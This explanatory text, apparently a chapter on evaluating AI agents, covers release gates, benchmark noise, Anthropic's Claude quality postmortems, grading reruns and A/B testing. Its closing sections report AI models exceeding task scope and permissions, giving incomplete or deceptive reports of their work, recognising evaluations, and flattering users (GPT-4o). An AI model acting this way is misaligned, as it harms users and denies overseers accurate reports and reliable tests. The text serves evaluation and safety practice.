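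That older version has to run again in the current sandbox and harness. Otherwise a change in memory limits or package versions could look like a change in the agent. The developer should also replace this reference version after a real improvement, since an agent that gains 5 points and then loses 4 would still beat the original. The new reference needs a fresh score, because using the highest score so far overstates how good the reference is, and later versions will seem to have got worse.

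### Three bugs that the benchmarks missed

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers because of three bugs in the software and servers that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Bug | Effect | Started | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
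| Server misconfiguration | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every affected answer had failed, this could have lowered the score on a benchmark of single answers by at most 0.8 points. The gate in the example above would have let a drop of that size through 79% of the time.

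On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse results than others, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

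Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand, and tries the change on small groups of users. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect users' complaints with particular changes.

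The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on what other operations ran and whether debugging tools were on. A December 2024 workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken systems, and continuous quality checks on the servers that users reach. A benchmark run on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect a routing error, however many tasks it contains. Anthropic also planned better tools for investigating user reports and added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

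A test for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than a success rate. If stray characters appeared in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 5,000 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one case, while the success rate would fall by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But developers can only write such a test for a symptom they have already thought of.

### A prompt change that passed weeks of testing

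In March and April 2026, three more changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why each one reached users.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the higher quality, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. More precise scores probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because Anthropic knew about the trade-off and misjudged what users wanted.

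On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. A typical benchmark would have missed the bug because its rollouts run without an hour's break.

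The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. After complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

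The size of the drop is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't give a standard error or say how many evaluations it ran, and selection tends to exaggerate the largest fall among many evaluations, just as it does the best score among many checkpoints. With 20 evaluations and a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest fall would average 2.8 points even if the instruction had no effect. A similar drop in two models is better evidence than a drop in one. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, because deleting a line from a prompt takes little effort.

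Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the public version of the product. Changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence will go through a longer trial period and a gradual release.

Running more evaluations catches more faults but raises more false alarms. If a developer applies the gate from the earlier example to ten independent measures, an equally good version has a 62% chance of failing at least one. The developer can rerun both versions on any measure the new version fails, and block the release only if the rerun also shows a fall of more than 2 points. This lowers the chance of wrongly blocking the release to 8%, provided the errors in the two measurements are independent. The gate would still catch a true fall of 5 points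 95% of the time.

### When wrong verdicts leave the choice unchanged

Grading errors don't always change a decision. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this on the published records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and test results determine which versions advance. The system doesn't train the language model. Its best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the runner-up had solved 87.

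Ding and colleagues fixed their decision rules before collecting the data. They then ran the tests six times on each saved patch from 1,929 evaluations, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

Only two evaluations gave mixed results across the six reruns, both on the same task. Another 23 (1.2%) gave the same verdict in every rerun but a different one from the original record. Seven of these differences followed a revision of the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that needed a website the researchers' isolated sandbox couldn't reach. The other seven are unexplained and didn't recur on a second machine. In a follow-up, rebuilt sandbox images changed the majority verdict in 16 evaluations.

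None of these changes affected which version came first. For that to happen, at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favour, but the unstable ones narrowed the lead by only one task. The 23 changed verdicts did not alter either version's total.

The study also compared the full system with two versions that each lacked one of its main features. In this comparison, seven changed verdicts could have altered first place. Although 23 verdicts changed, none involved the second-place variant. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the stable ranking both to the size of the lead and to which systems the changes affected.

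The result is weak evidence about close decisions. The researchers knew the margins in advance, all 1,929 evaluations came from three Python projects, and they reran the tests but not the agents. If the top two versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the 6.5-point lead could be luck even with perfect tests, although a paired comparison would be more precise. But the consistent reruns do suggest that most of the run-to-run variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified comes from the agents, not the tests.

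Earlier choices in the system relied on much less evidence. According to the released code, a version had to solve at least four of its first ten tasks before moving on to a larger set. A version with a true success rate of 50% would fail this test 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass 35% of the time. The archived history conflicts with that rule, so Ding and colleagues couldn't check whether rerunning the tests would have changed these choices.

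Errors that favour one agent's style are more dangerous than scattered ones. In another part of the study, the researchers selected tasks in which the reference fix changed a software package's version. A grader using an offline package store built from the reference fixes rejected 6 of 15 patches that the official tests had accepted, because those patches needed other versions. An agent that often chose other versions could lose its lead under such a grader, even if it wrote better code.

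### Testing on live users

Offline tests can finish in hours, while an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach statistical significance, according to Anthropic's guide. But an A/B test measures what happens in real use. In a *staged release*, which is similar, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches the results, and expands the share if nothing goes wrong.

The size of the first group determines how long this takes. Suppose a product handles 100,000 conversations a day, 10% of them contain a complaint, and the new version raises this to 12%. The developer needs about 2,100 conversations with the new version for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Collecting them takes two days if 1% of conversations go to the new version and about five and a half hours if 10% do. If the complaint rate rises only to 11%, a 1% group takes almost eight days.

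A small first group is most useful against severe faults, which become obvious after a few conversations. If the developer takes an hour to react, such a fault reaches about 42 conversations in a 1% release and about 4,200 in a full one. A small group helps less with mild faults, because the developer needs roughly the same number of affected conversations to detect them whatever the size of the group.

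When releases are hours apart, the next version may arrive before a live test has found a mild fault in the current one. If the developer instead keeps a small group of users on an older version for several weeks, comparing newer releases with that version can reveal losses too small to detect from one release to the next.

Checking the results repeatedly creates another selection effect. If the developer tests for significance after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, an unchanged version has about a 19% chance of looking different, compared with 5% for a single test. The developer can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance or using a stricter threshold for each check.

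*AgentX* (2026) describes a release process that allows for uncertain results. Software agents develop changes to the recommendation system of the video app Kuaishou. Each change first goes to a small share of traffic for a minimum period, then through an A/B test that ends in a verdict of KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. A change can get KEEP only if its main benefit is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum, and if other important measures show no unacceptable damage. Severe damage blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to a person for review. If data are missing, the software shifts or shortens the period it analyses and doesn't treat the incomplete result as final.

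In three weeks, this process produced 10 launch-ready changes from 374 ideas. It selected changes partly by statistical significance, so their measured benefits are probably somewhat too high. The agents modified a recommendation system rather than a language model, but a developer could use the same three verdicts for new versions of an agent.

A live test is only as good as its metric. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o did well in an A/B test because users liked it, and Cursor's A/B test of Composer counted the edits that stayed in the codebase, whether or not they were correct. User feedback is also sparse and skews towards severe problems, according to Anthropic's guide, so a mild decline may produce few reports.

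A rollback also provides evidence about the cause. If complaints fall once the old version returns, the change probably caused them. This is harder to judge when faults overlap, because removing one of three active bugs, as Anthropic had in late August 2025, may leave many of the complaints in place. Anthropic also rolled back the code that exposed the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model. Waiting for proof would have exposed users to a possible fault for longer. Rolling back an agent prevents further damage but can't recall an email it has sent or undo a payment it has made.

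### A release that internal tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some respects, such as being less lazy, but fell short in staying within the scope of its task and its permissions, and in how it reported its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press reports didn't name.

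Without the scores and their standard errors, outsiders can't tell how far the differences exceeded the noise. The decision still shows why a release gate needs separate conditions for different behaviours. If all the results had been averaged, less laziness could have offset more unauthorized actions. Caution also made sense because an agent that exceeds its permissions can do lasting damage, while a false alarm only delays a product.

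Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released it even though problems with reporting were one reason it had given for holding back GPT-6.1.

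GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better during tests than with users, a release gate based on those tests will overestimate its safety.
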